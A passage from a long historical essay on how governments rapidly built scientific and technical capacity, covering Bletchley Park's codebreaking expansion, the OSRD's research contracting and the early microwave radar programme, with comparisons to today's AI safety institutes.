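# Historical precedents for rapidly creating state scientific and technical capacity

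## The bodies compared and how to date competence

State capacity is a government's ability to do a job itself, or to direct and check others who do it. In science and technology, the job may be breaking a cipher, building a reactor, choosing a vaccine or testing software. Governments usually acquire such abilities slowly, through decades of hiring, training and building laboratories. But several times since the late 1930s, the British and American governments tried to acquire a technical ability they lacked, or had only on a small scale, within months or a few years. Some of these attempts were crash programmes, which accept higher cost and risk to finish sooner. The subject became topical again in 2023, when governments began to found institutes to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

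A state can be good at one task and poor at another. The Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter?* reports that many countries' performance in the Covid-19 pandemic did not match earlier indicators of their preparedness. Peru and Mongolia have almost the same income per head, yet from 2020 to 2022 Peru had 45% more deaths than expected and Mongolia 1.4% more. Competence can vary just as widely within one government. In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama mentions the "islands of excellence" inside the Brazilian state, which a national average would hide. It therefore makes more sense to ask how a particular body became competent at a particular task than how capable its government was.

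### Why a government cannot simply buy expertise

A government with money but no experts can hire a company, but it will have trouble judging whether it asked for the right thing, whether the price is fair and whether the work is good unless it asks the company or one of its rivals. An early official treatment of this problem is the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report after the bureau's director, David Bell. President Kennedy ordered the review when federal spending on research and development was growing very fast. It had been about $100 million a year before the Second World War, and the Bureau expected it to be $12.4 billion in fiscal year 1963. About 80% of the money went to institutions outside the government.

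The Bureau started from the principle that officials who answer to the President and Congress should decide what research to fund, who does it, when and at what cost, and should evaluate the results. They may take advice on all of this, but they need to know enough to judge it. Otherwise they merely approve decisions their outside advisers have made, which the Bureau called "de facto technical decisionmaking". The Bureau also warned that a long series of contracts, even if each is sensible on its own, wears away the government's ability to manage any of them, partly because contractors compete with it for the same scarce scientists.

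The Bureau recommended that the government continue to rely heavily on universities and companies. It also wanted the government to have in-house competence, meaning enough expertise among its own staff to specify, judge and reject contractors' work. American writers on procurement call an agency with this ability a "smart buyer", and British officials call it an "intelligent client".

The main obstacle in 1962 was pay. Kennedy (1962), in a *Letter to the President of the Senate*, told Congress that the government could not hope to have enough scientists and engineers unless it paid salaries reasonably comparable to private ones. The Bell Report came from agency heads who stood to gain from higher pay scales, so they were not disinterested, but governments had the same difficulty recruiting AI researchers in 2023.

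*Government’s approach to technology suppliers* (2025), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes problems that arise when departments buy large computer systems without enough technical expertise. Departments could present an investment case without assessing in detail whether the system was technically feasible. Some chief digital officers joined the discussion only after their department had signed the contract. Commercial teams sometimes removed requirements that specialists considered essential and counted the deletion as a saving. In five large programmes, including the welfare reform Universal Credit, costs rose by more than £3 billion, at least 26% above the original forecasts, and delays totalled at least 29 years. The report treats the commercial approach as one factor in these problems, so the £3 billion does not measure the cost of missing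 expertise.

The damage can also start before there is a contract. According to the Niskanen Center's *AI in government*, American federal agencies that outsource most of their computing work tend to let vendors define the problem too, and the vendors define it to their own benefit.

There is some disagreement about how much technical work a government must do itself to remain able to judge work done by others. Government Executive's *Stop Outsourcing Know-How* (2004), an opinion article in a magazine for federal managers, argues that engineers become competent by "doing" and that agencies that only watch their contractors eventually lose the ability to oversee them. If so, a government should do some real engineering itself even where a contractor would be cheaper. The American war research effort of the 1940s is a partial counterexample. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*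 (Gross and Sampat, 2021) recounts how the effort's leaders chose at their first meeting to contract research out rather than perform it. They could judge the work because they were scientists and engineers who had learned their trade in universities and industry. Experience gained elsewhere goes out of date, though, so the argument for doing engineering in-house is stronger for a permanent agency than for one due to close in five years.

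### The seven bodies

**Bletchley Park** was the English country house where Britain's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, worked during the Second World War. The agency's task was to read enemy communications, above all German military messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. This was urgent because German submarines threatened the Atlantic convoys that supplied Britain.

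**The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD)** organised American civilian science for the same war. President Roosevelt created its forerunner, the National Defense Research Committee, on 27 June 1940, days after the fall of France. A group led by the engineer Vannevar Bush had warned that the United States was unprepared for modern war. OSRD followed a year later, took in the committee, added medical research and closed in 1947.

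**The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC)** was the civilian agency that took charge of American nuclear weapons and nuclear research in January 1947 and lasted until 1975. It took over from the Manhattan Project, the army programme that had built the atomic bomb. Many wartime scientists were going back to their universities, and the government wanted to keep the laboratories and plants working.

**The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA)** opened in October 1958 to run the American civilian space programme, and it still does. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit a year earlier, and Congress and the public feared that the United States had fallen behind.

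**The Government Digital Service** began in 2011 as a Cabinet Office team set up to rebuild the British government's websites and online services. Ministers were reacting to years of expensive computer projects and dependence on a few large suppliers, not to a single emergency. By February 2025, the service belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Public Accounts Committee, 2025).

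**The US Digital Service** did similar work from the White House, lending engineers to federal agencies. The Obama administration founded it in August 2014, after HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, failed at its launch in October 2013. In January 2025 President Trump renamed it the United States DOGE Service and gave it a different mission.

**The UK Vaccine Taskforce** was a team of officials and outside specialists that the British government formed in spring 2020 to secure Covid-19 vaccines. It had to place orders before anyone knew which vaccines would work, while the disease was killing hundreds of people a day in Britain. Other public bodies took over its functions in 2022.

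All seven are known mainly for their successes, so they are a skewed sample. A feature they share may also be found in programmes that failed, and only a comparison with weaker programmes can show whether it made a difference.

### AI institutes and the comparison with earlier bodies

An AI institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, describes expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the American government trying to catch up. A government in this position is mainly checking whether a company's statements about its own product are true, rather than buying the product, but it needs the same kind of in-house competence that the Bell Report asked for in a buyer. The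 Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British team that grew into an AI institute, justified its existence by saying that without a neutral third party, AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

The British team started in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, calls the center the US government's primary hub for tracking advanced AI.

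From the start, ministers compared the British body with the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a press release of April 2023, described the new body as "modelled on the success of" that earlier taskforce. In June, the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* repeated the comparison and promised the same agility and delegated authority. The September progress report praised the team's new director for "General Groves" energy, a reference to Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project.

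The Vaccine Taskforce has remained the favourite model. A later UK government cited it again in July 2026, in *AI to power change at the heart of government*, when it created a separate AI Taskforce to direct its AI strategy and spread AI through public services. The same announcement moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Press releases of this kind are good evidence of what ministers wanted to imitate, but not of whether the new bodies worked like the old one.

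### Three dates, and what a body inherits

Claims about speed are hard to compare because people measure between different start and end dates. Three dates help make them comparable.

The *founding decision* is the date on which someone with authority decided to create the body, and every timing starts from it. Identifying it can take some care. The British government announced its AI taskforce in March 2023, funded it in April and named the chair in June. The September progress report counted 11 weeks of work "from a standing start", which puts the start in late June. Counting from the March announcement gives about 25 weeks. For OSRD, counting from the order of June 1941 would leave out the first year's work of the National Defense Research Committee and make the organisation look a year faster than it was.

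A body's *first useful result* is the first output that its users acted on, such as a decoded message that led naval commanders to reroute a convoy, or advice that led ministers to sign a purchase. A demonstration or published study counts only once someone outside the body acts on it.

*Dependable performance* begins when the body starts to deliver its main output routinely and at the scale needed. This can come long after the first useful result. For example, a laboratory may have one working radar set when an air force needs thousands. In a passage that Gross and Sampat quote, James Conant, the chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee from 1941, described the basic problem of wartime science as connecting the laboratory, the pilot plant and the factory with each other and with the battlefront.

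The dates mean little unless we also know each body's *inherited capacity*, the staff, laboratories, data or methods that existed before the founding decision and passed to the new body. The AEC took over laboratories that were already running. NASA grew out of an older aeronautical research agency, so Petrovic (1982) begins its organisational history in 1915. The inheritance could also be an invention, such as the cavity magnetron, which a British mission brought to the United States in the autumn of 1940 and which became the key input to the American radar programme.

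An invented example shows how much the starting date matters. Suppose that in January 2030 a health ministry decides to create an Epidemic Forecasting Office. In January 2031 hospitals order extra supplies based on the office's first forecast, and the minister announces that the office has succeeded within a year. But the office's forecasters, their software and their hospital data all came from a university unit that opened in January 2021, so the first useful result came ten years after that work began. If the forecasts become reliable every week and for every region only in January 2033, reliability took three years from the ministry's decision and twelve from the opening of the unit.

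Both sets of figures are correct, but the shorter ones are a fair guide only for a government that has a similar unit to absorb. The longer ones apply to a government that would have to build everything first. Every forecaster went to school and every laboratory rests on earlier science, so inherited capacity is limited here to things that demonstrably passed to the new body. A country's general stock of universities and firms helps any such effort but is not counted as inherited capacity.

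### Why staff and money are poor measures

New bodies often report progress in numbers of people and sums of money, which are easiest to count. When Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June 2023, the department that housed the Frontier AI Taskforce employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of collective experience, and the progress report suggested that, if this was the metric for state capacity, capacity had risen by an order of magnitude. Recruitment was quick by civil service standards, but years of experience are an input and do not show whether the team could find a dangerous flaw in a model or whether anyone would act on the finding. Funding is an input too, so the further £120 million for the AI Security Institute announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) shows only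 what the government was willing to spend.

An organisation with large resources can still perform poorly. The National Audit Office counted about 28,000 people in digital and data work across the British government and 6,000 in its commercial function, but still found that government "struggles to act as an intelligent client". Only 15 people in the commercial function focused on the 19 largest digital suppliers. Fukuyama makes a similar point about tax revenue, a common measure of state capacity, because a government may waste what it collects. He also notes that a poor state in north-east Brazil achieved very good results with few resources. An organisation can also copy the outward form of a successful one without being able to do the same work, and the Economics Observatory distinguishes this "formal (mimicked)" capability from real capability.

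Inputs have some value as evidence. The hiring was necessary because one researcher could not have tested the products of several AI companies. An eleven-week-old body also has little else to report.

Outputs are also an imperfect measure. The World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* describes a profession split into two camps, one of which would judge states by what they produce. Fukuyama belongs to the other, arguing that results such as literacy depend on families and society as well as on government, and that the quality of public services is hard to measure. These objections are weaker for a narrow technical task with identifiable users, who either could or could not read the message or fly the spacecraft. They still apply to a vaccine programme, which depends on the companies that develop the vaccines, and where a competent team may back a sensible candidate that fails in trials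 while a careless team gets lucky. Repetition helps to tell skill from luck, so dependable performance is stronger evidence than a first useful result. When a body makes only a few very large decisions, as a vaccine buyer does, there is less repetition to judge by, and one also has to look at how well it chose with the information it had at the time.

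## Recruiting outside experts: Bletchley Park, 1938 to 1945

Bletchley Park's codebreakers had to find new Enigma keys every day. German operators set up their machines according to a key that lasted 24 hours, and anyone who worked it out could read every message that used it. In 1939 Britain needed people who could find the keys, and by 1941 it also needed large numbers of clerks, typists and machine operators to help find them while the messages were still useful. It recruited the codebreakers mainly through personal contacts at Oxford and Cambridge, and most of the other staff through the armed forces.

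### A small, secretive agency

The Government Code and Cypher School began work in November 1919 with 53 employees, combining the codebreaking offices that the navy and army had run during the First World War. It publicly advised government departments on keeping their messages secret, and covertly worked to read those of other governments.

Money was short for most of the next twenty years. Bokša's *The evolution of the British secret service* puts the staff at 80 to 90 for much of the period up to 1935, including about 30 codebreakers. Alastair Denniston, the former language teacher who headed the agency, later called it an adopted child of the Foreign Office "with no family rights". In 1935 the Treasury let him hire thirteen more clerks, but only for six months at a time. It agreed to more permanent posts in 1937, after Denniston reported that the staff were keeping up only by working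 overtime.

Secrecy also held the agency back. British governments made decrypted Soviet messages public in 1920, 1923 and 1927, and each time the Soviet Union moved to a more secure cipher. Denniston became very careful to keep the agency's existence secret. In 1923 the armed services proposed that the agency approach university mathematicians to build a reserve of codebreakers for wartime. The agency refused because too many people would hear of it.

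Codebreaking required different skills as governments adopted cipher machines. Britain's codebreakers in the First World War had done well with linguists, historians and classicists, who understood how languages work and how often each letter appears. Enigma changed its substitution alphabet with every key the operator pressed, so counting letters was little help. Codebreakers had to reason about the machine itself, which was closer to mathematics.

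Historians disagree about when the agency began recruiting mathematicians. Smith (2021), in *Bletchley Park and Big Science*, writes that it did so from at least 1929, whereas Bokša dates the change of policy to 1938. Denniston's letters suggest interest but little urgency. Denniston wrote that a mathematical mind was probably the most suitable, but that several classicists were among the agency's ablest people. The mathematicians who worked on Enigma certainly came late. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, report that Peter Twinn joined full-time in February 1939. Alan Turing had taken a course with the agency by the summer of 1938, but reported to Bletchley only on 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war.

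### Finding "men of the professor type"

The wartime expansion began in 1937, when Admiral Hugh Sinclair told Denniston to identify people who could join the agency as soon as war broke out. Sinclair, who headed the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and was also responsible for the codebreakers, had become convinced that war was coming.

Denniston recruited from the universities, as the navy's codebreakers had done in the previous war. Some of his colleagues from that war had become academics and could suggest names. Spartacus Educational's *Alastair Denniston* quotes Josh Cooper, who worked for Denniston, recalling that he dined at Oxford and Cambridge colleges and came home with promises from lecturers to attend a training course. The agency ran introductory courses in 1938, and people who had taken them then recommended colleagues and students. This produced an emergency list of what Denniston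 called "men of the professor type". They stayed in their university jobs until the agency needed them, so the list cost little in peacetime. Denniston began to call them up in September 1939.

*'Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs'* (Smith, 2018) uses Denniston's correspondence to show that the agency recruited from a narrow pool. It wanted young people of steady temperament with a first-class degree, preferably from Oxford or Cambridge, and a recommendation from someone it already trusted. In 1937 it rejected a 33-year-old applicant as too old. Denniston was reluctant to advertise posts at the University of London, whose last few candidates had been unsatisfactory, and he generally avoided looking for women. During the war the agency offered temporary senior staff a generous £600 a year to translate Italian messages, and asked for men "if possible".

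Women used personal connections too. Newnham College's *Research uncovers secrets of Newnham women sent to codebreak at Bletchley Park* traces how more than 70 former students of this Cambridge women's college came to work there, partly through three women with links to the agency. Two had codebreaker brothers. The third, Ray Strachey, was married to a codebreaker and ran the Women's Employment Federation, which in 1939 took on compiling a register of women with specialist experience. Only two women had been on the agency's pre-war reserve list.

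Recruiting through acquaintances was quick, and it let the agency hire for work it could not describe. But it relied on the belief that people from the right schools and universities would keep secrets. This was wrong at least once, since John Cairncross, a translator at Bletchley, passed decrypted messages to Moscow.

When the *Daily Telegraph* held a crossword contest in 1942, Bletchley's codebreakers had already been reading Enigma messages for two years, and the agency had employed about 900 people since early 1941. The contest is largely why crossword enthusiasts are prominent in the popular story of Bletchley, but it came too late to explain the early successes.

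### What the Poles handed over

Poland had begun much earlier. In 1932 its cipher bureau hired three young mathematicians, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, to work on Enigma, and they read German messages for much of the decade. They had help from French intelligence, which had bought documents from an informant in the German cipher office. The French gave Britain two of these documents in 1931. According to the official history of British intelligence, as quoted on the history blog Coldspur, the British codebreakers showed no great interest in working with the French on them.

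The Polish method exploited a mistake in German procedure. For each message, the operator chose three letters as the starting position of the machine's rotors and enciphered them twice at the head of the message. The first and fourth letters of the resulting six therefore stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Sometimes the two enciphered letters in a pair were also identical, which could happen only at certain rotor settings. Zygalski made sheets of paper with a hole for each of those settings. The codebreakers stacked the sheets that matched a day's messages and looked for places where light shone through all of them, which marked the few settings still possible.

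In July 1939, with a German invasion imminent, the Poles explained their methods to British and French codebreakers and gave each country a working replica of the Enigma machine. It is unclear how far the British would have got without this help. Smith writes that the agency had largely given up on the German military versions of Enigma by 1939. Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician who joined in September, believed that a small team under the classicist Dilly Knox had nearly succeeded and had missed only one guess, which looked obvious afterwards. Either way, Britain was not reading German military Enigma before the July meeting but was six months later.

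### From the first breaks to routine reading

Bletchley had to make hundreds of sheets before it could use the Polish method. Welchman (1986) concluded in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe* that Turing took a set of the sheets to the Polish codebreakers, who had escaped to France, on 17 January 1940. Both groups began to read some German army and air force messages almost at once.

That autumn, Knox had sent Welchman, a new recruit, to another building to study the call signs on intercepted messages. The call signs led him to realise that a single daily key would open hundreds of messages, far more than a few scholars could handle. He planned an organisation in which separate teams would direct radio interception, find the keys, decode the messages and extract intelligence from them. Edward Travis, Denniston's deputy, won approval for the plan, and recruitment began before anyone at Bletchley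 had broken a wartime key.

In May 1940 the Germans stopped enciphering the starting position twice, and the sheets became useless. For several months the codebreakers depended on careless German operators. John Herivel, one of Welchman's students, had predicted that some operators would begin the day with the rotors still close to where they had been when setting up the machine. After the invasion of France, enough operators did this to give away the key.

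Welchman argued that if the team had not been in place by May 1940, Enigma might never have yielded much useful intelligence. He was judging his own achievement more than forty years later, but the order of events supports his claim. A government that had waited for proof before hiring would have had almost nobody to look for a new method when the old one failed.

The bombe, an electromechanical machine that Turing designed and Welchman improved, was the more lasting solution because it did not depend on the double encipherment. A codebreaker began with a crib, a guess that a stretch of cipher stood for a particular German phrase, such as a routine heading. The bombe then ran through the possible rotor positions and stopped at any that did not contradict the guess, and staff tested each stop by hand. Smith dates the arrival of the prototype to May 1940. The machines were expensive and nobody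 knew whether they would work, so Travis and the veteran codebreaker Frank Birch had to fight for the money. Production was slow. Smith counts only six machines by late summer 1941, while Welchman remembered between eight and twelve.

The first useful result is harder to date, but it came no later than autumn 1940, about three years after Sinclair's instruction and one year after the outbreak of war. In April 1940 only about 30 officers outside the codebreaking agency and MI6 knew where the intelligence came from, and others received it disguised as reports from agents. In September and October decoded messages showed that Hitler had given up the plan to invade England and was moving forces out of France. Welchman and Travis used this to argue for more staff and intercept stations before the fighting spread to the Balkans and Africa, and the air force opened a large new station.

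Naval Enigma was harder to break. Turing's section needed captured material, which it obtained in March 1941, and by June it was reading U-boat messages. Dependable performance took longer. Welchman described the work on army and air force messages as running smoothly by August 1941, but two months later he signed a letter about long delays. He dated the best period from autumn 1942, when commanders also had the forces and communications to use the intelligence. Reaching that point took about five years from the decision to prepare, and would almost certainly have taken longer without the Polish work.

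### Clerks, machines and a letter to Churchill

The agency grew about forty-fivefold during the war.

| Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 1919 | 53 | Smith |
| September 1939 | about 200 | Smith |
| Early 1941 | about 900 | Bokša |
| End of March 1943 | just under 3,800 | Smith |
| January 1945 | 8,955 | Smith |

About three quarters of the staff at the end were women. Most of the increase was in people who ran machines and moved paper. Each bombe needed ten operators to run around the clock, so the 200 or so that Britain eventually built required more than 2,000 people. Most of these operators came from the Women's Royal Naval Service, whose numbers at the agency rose from 159 in March 1942 to 2,546 in the winter of 1944. Another 400 people ran the punched-card index of old messages, which the codebreakers searched for cribs.

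In 1941 Bletchley Park could not get enough support staff. On 21 October Turing, Welchman and two other senior codebreakers, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, wrote directly to the prime minister, Winston Churchill. The punched-card section had stopped its night shifts for lack of staff, which delayed finding the naval keys by at least twelve hours every day. Messages from the Middle East had been going undecoded since May. The four asked for about twenty untrained clerks, about twenty trained typists, and enough naval women to test the results from the bombes. They wrote that it was hard to convince the officials who allocated labour of the importance of "a very small section with numerically trivial requirements"; University of Virginia's *Letter to Winson Churchill* reproduces the full text. Secrecy made this harder, because most of those officials could not know what the staff were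 for.

Churchill had visited Bletchley a few weeks before the codebreakers' request. The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill’s help from Bletchley Park* shows the note he wrote the day after the request, ordering that it be given "extreme priority". On 18 November his chief military assistant reported that the staff were arriving very quickly. The months-long staff shortage had begun to ease within four weeks, but only because the codebreakers had ignored the chain of command.

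The letter also damaged Denniston, whose subordinates had obtained in a day what he had not. Sections of the agency were already fighting over the few bombes and over who should control the intelligence. In February 1942 Denniston moved to London with about 250 people to work on diplomatic and commercial ciphers, and Travis took over Bletchley. Accounts differ on what Denniston did wrong. Bokša describes a leader who could not delegate and ran a growing organisation as a one-man operation. *Alastair Denniston*, a short biography by the Bletchley Park museum, maintains that he believed in delegation but had too little influence in Whitehall. Coldspur adds that he made two long journeys to North America in 1941, had an operation, and insisted that the agency stick to codebreaking when its users also needed help with interpretation. Denniston had been good at finding talented people and getting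 them to cooperate in an agency of 90. By 1942 the job was mainly to compete with other departments for labour and machines. Travis did so energetically. In October 1942, according to a National Archives catalogue entry, he asked for permission to recruit intelligence officers from all three services regardless of their age, fitness or current job.

### Eccentrics or a factory

Academic historians have largely rejected the picture, often found in films and popular histories, of Bletchley as a group of eccentric geniuses who muddled through. The historian Jon Agar described the Bletchley of 1944 as an industrial enterprise with a fine division of labour, a very large staff, and machines used wherever work piled up. Christopher Grey, who studies organisations, agrees that it industrialised, but he and his colleague Andrew Sturdy found the change messier and less uniform than Agar did. The codebreakers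 and translators kept the informal habits of a university, while managers ran the machine rooms like a factory.

Smith goes further and compares Bletchley with Big Science, the very large state research projects typified by the Manhattan Project. The full cost is unknown because the government hid the money in several departments' budgets, but Smith can trace nearly £12 million, approaching the price of two battleships. The British Tabulating Machine Company, which built the bombes, supplied almost £3 million of equipment. Post Office engineers designed Colossus, an early electronic computer for attacking a different German cipher, and delivered the prototype after eleven months. Outside organisations therefore provided much of Bletchley's engineering ability, and its own staff knew enough to tell them what to build.

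The popular picture is partly true of the first year, when a handful of academics kept the work going with ideas such as Herivel's. It fits 1941 poorly, when the codebreakers were asking Churchill for typists rather than more mathematicians. Even the research was methodical. Codes and Ciphers reproduces an internal report describing how codebreakers in one section alternated between research and daily operations, usually switching every week. Most of the important ideas came from routine work, and the research periods gave people time to develop them.

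### Germany's mathematicians

Germany had at least as much mathematical talent to draw on as Britain. Weierud and Zabell identify dozens of mathematicians who worked in German codebreaking and cipher security, including Ernst Witt and Oswald Teichmüller, who both have mathematical concepts named after them. Three others later became presidents of the German Mathematical Society. Germany also had plenty of staff, with nearly 13,000 people in the air force's signals intelligence service alone by the end of the war.

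Germany brought mathematicians into its cipher work late. The armed forces' cipher bureau hired its first in 1937, and most of the others came in 1940 or later. Many arrived through friends and former teachers, much as in Britain. They were spread across six organisations that mostly did not cooperate, serving the armed forces high command, the army, the navy, the air force, the Foreign Office and the Nazi leadership.

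These mathematicians did well when someone gave them a clear question and acted on the answer. In autumn 1939 the German army set up a small unit to check the security of its own ciphers. Three of its first members, at least two of them from insurance companies, had apparently never worked on ciphers before. They soon noticed that enciphering the starting position twice was dangerous, and persuaded the army to stop. This change made Bletchley's sheets useless in May 1940. But the army could not impose it on everyone, and the navy was still using the old procedure in some cases in mid-1944.

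Later warnings had less effect. The German army did not let its experts study its own radio traffic, so they could not see its operators' mistakes. In 1942 the experts told the signals staff that an enemy could solve all the army's hand ciphers. The staff replied that Germany had won all its battles with these ciphers and saw no reason to burden the troops with new ones. After the war, Otto Buggisch, a mathematician in the army's codebreaking unit, listed five weaknesses in Enigma, including the small number of rotors and the regular movement of one of them. American analysts concluded in 1946 that correcting any one of these weaknesses could have prevented the Allies from breaking Enigma.

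Most of this evidence comes from interrogations of German prisoners, who had a motive to blame their commanders. But they did not know that the Allies had read Enigma, so their accounts were not simply hindsight.

The mathematicians on both sides saw what was wrong, and both had trouble with officials who did not understand their work. The British could get a decision from the prime minister in a day, but the Germans had to persuade the officers who had chosen the ciphers they were criticising. Prejudice also lasted longer in parts of the German system. A senior air force codebreaker dismissed academic mathematicians as people who merely calculated how many possibilities a cipher had, and thought that all-male units did better work. Denniston had also preferred men, but the British agency needed women to run its machines and soon recruited them in large numbers.

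The comparison is limited because it sets Britain's success in attacking ciphers against Germany's failure to protect them, which is a different task. Germany was better at attacking ciphers than at protecting them. Its naval codebreakers often read British messages, apparently with few or no leading mathematicians. The two countries also started from different points. Four of the German army's mathematicians worked on Typex, Britain's equivalent of Enigma, and gave up because they did not know the wiring inside its rotors, whereas Britain had received a working Enigma, including the wiring, from the Poles before the war began.

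## Paying universities and companies for research: the Office of Scientific Research and Development

The United States left most of its scientists outside government and paid universities and companies for their work, whereas Bletchley Park brought scholars into government service. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) puts the peak staff of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) at about 1,500, of whom 850 were full-time and paid. But by October 1941 OSRD's research already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists.

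### From one page to a federal agency

In 1940 Vannevar Bush was president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation. He also chaired the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal body on which military officers and civilians jointly directed research on flight. Bush wanted a similar committee for all other weapons. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), a reissue of OSRD's official history, recounts that he had a colleague draft an act of Congress to create it in May. After the German army advanced through France, Bush went straight to President Roosevelt.

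Roosevelt approved Bush's one-page proposal for the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) on 12 June 1940, about two weeks before the order establishing it. Formally, the NDRC belonged to the Council of National Defense, an inactive committee of cabinet secretaries left over from 1916. According to the historian Larry Owens in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (1994), this arrangement quickly gave the NDRC the power to sign contracts and easy access to presidential funds.

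Bush recruited most of the members by telephone. They included Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); James Conant, president of Harvard; Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences; and Richard Tolman, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The other members were the commissioner of patents and one officer each from the army and the navy.

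Once NDRC's members had decided to contract research out, they needed to know who could do it. Jewett wrote to 725 colleges and universities, and Conant asked fifty of the strongest what they were exceptionally good at. By early August they had a directory. On 29 August, eleven weeks after Roosevelt approved the committee, NDRC approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions, and work was well under way by the start of the September term.

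After a year NDRC had written more than 200 contracts, but it had little scope to turn research into finished equipment and no responsibility for military medicine. *Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) addressed both problems on 28 June by creating OSRD, whose director answered to the president and could contract with universities, companies and individuals. A new Committee on Medical Research joined NDRC under the director. According to the US National Archives' *Prologue Magazine*, NDRC could now only advise and assist. Bush, as director, made the final decisions.

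Bush used this access to Roosevelt sparingly, but other agencies knew about it. Money was rarely a problem. NDRC drew on the president's discretionary funds and OSRD on appropriations from Congress. Annual spending rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43. When Congress was late with the appropriations in July 1941, MIT's trustees guaranteed up to $500,000 for the salaries of key radar researchers, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. personally guaranteed the same amount.

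### How the research contract worked

Before the war the federal government paid for very little outside research except in agriculture, so OSRD had to invent much of its contract. A normal government contract describes what the supplier must deliver, and suppliers compete on price. In a letter of December 1945, quoted by Owens, Bush explained that this could not work for research because neither side knows what the research will find or what it will cost. The contract therefore cannot contain specifications or go to the lowest bidder. An OSRD contractor promised only to investigate a stated problem and report by a certain date, and OSRD paid whether or not the work solved it. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat 2020) describes this as buying research services rather than any specific output.

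A contract this loose gave OSRD little legal control over the contractor, so it mattered a great deal who chose the problem and the people. Ideas came from OSRD's own specialists, the armed services and Allied governments. The specialists turned each idea into a proposal with a plan, a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. NDRC voted on the proposals every week and sent them to Bush, who could also authorise urgent work immediately. In medicine, the laboratories usually made the proposals, and committees of outside researchers graded them. Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the current war. This favoured the atomic bomb over advanced rockets, which Bush regarded as weapons for a later war.

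Contracts typically ran for about six months, on the understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. OSRD could therefore end a project without proving that the contractor had failed. Reviewers could deal with a proposal within a week, and contractors nearly always began on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Baxter attributed some of this speed to the agency's small size, because Bush or the executive secretary, Irvin Stewart, was always available to decide. In a large department, the necessary officials might have taken two weeks to agree.

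OSRD repaid contractors' costs on the principle of "no gain, no loss". It covered salaries, equipment and overhead, which is a share of the contractor's general expenses, such as buildings and administration. Paying overhead was new and made large projects affordable for universities, but the amount was difficult to calculate. MIT charged overhead at 50% on its smaller contracts and negotiated upper limits, and OSRD settled the final amounts with its largest contractors only at the end of the war.

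Patents caused more trouble. Under NDRC's first contracts, the government alone decided who would own an invention, and several companies refused to sign. They were asked to lend their best researchers at cost, often for work close to their own products, and the government might then license the results to their competitors. After long negotiations, NDRC offered companies the first right to patent what they invented in return for a permanent, royalty-free licence for military purposes. NDRC had wanted the licence to cover all government uses but did not get this. It kept the original terms for medical research and for large university laboratories where the government had paid for most of the equipment and staff.

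Each project had at least one liaison officer from the army or navy, who arranged tests and told the researchers what the users needed. Officers often moved to other posts just as they became useful. Civilians also had to work out which part of each service was responsible for what. For example, one navy bureau was responsible for aircraft gun turrets and another for the gunsights. Some military organisations did not want help. The Naval Research Laboratory saw NDRC as a competitor, and the army's Ordnance Department had little interest in its advice on tanks. From 1943 OSRD had a field service that sent scientists to the war zones, partly because soldiers testing new devices without expert help often misused them or drew the wrong conclusions.

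When nobody knew which method would work, OSRD often paid for several. It pursued five ways of making material for an atomic bomb and had abandoned one by May 1943, when the army's Manhattan Project took over the work. In the search for a malaria drug, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The best of them, chloroquine, came too late for the war. Soldiers instead took atabrine, a drug already sold before the war, which OSRD's tests had shown by 1943 to be safe and effective. Funding several methods at once therefore meant that much of the research had no wartime use.

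### Microwave radar, 1940 to 1943

Radar detects ships and aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. Microwaves, which are very short radio waves, would allow radar sets small enough for aircraft and precise enough to aim guns. In the summer of 1940, an NDRC committee under Alfred Loomis, a wealthy amateur physicist with a private laboratory, looked for a way to generate microwaves. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre founded later, the committee found no source powerful enough.

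The cavity magnetron that the British mission brought in September solved this problem. This vacuum tube produced strong microwaves with a wavelength of ten centimetres. Britain was under attack and wanted American help to develop it. Loomis's committee and the British visitors planned a research programme in three weeks, and MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE* dates the choice of MIT as the programme's site to October. The new centre was called the Radiation Laboratory to suggest that it did nuclear physics, which at the time seemed to have no military use. Its director, Lee DuBridge, came from the University of Rochester, and the committee recruited the core staff at a physics conference that happened to be at MIT.

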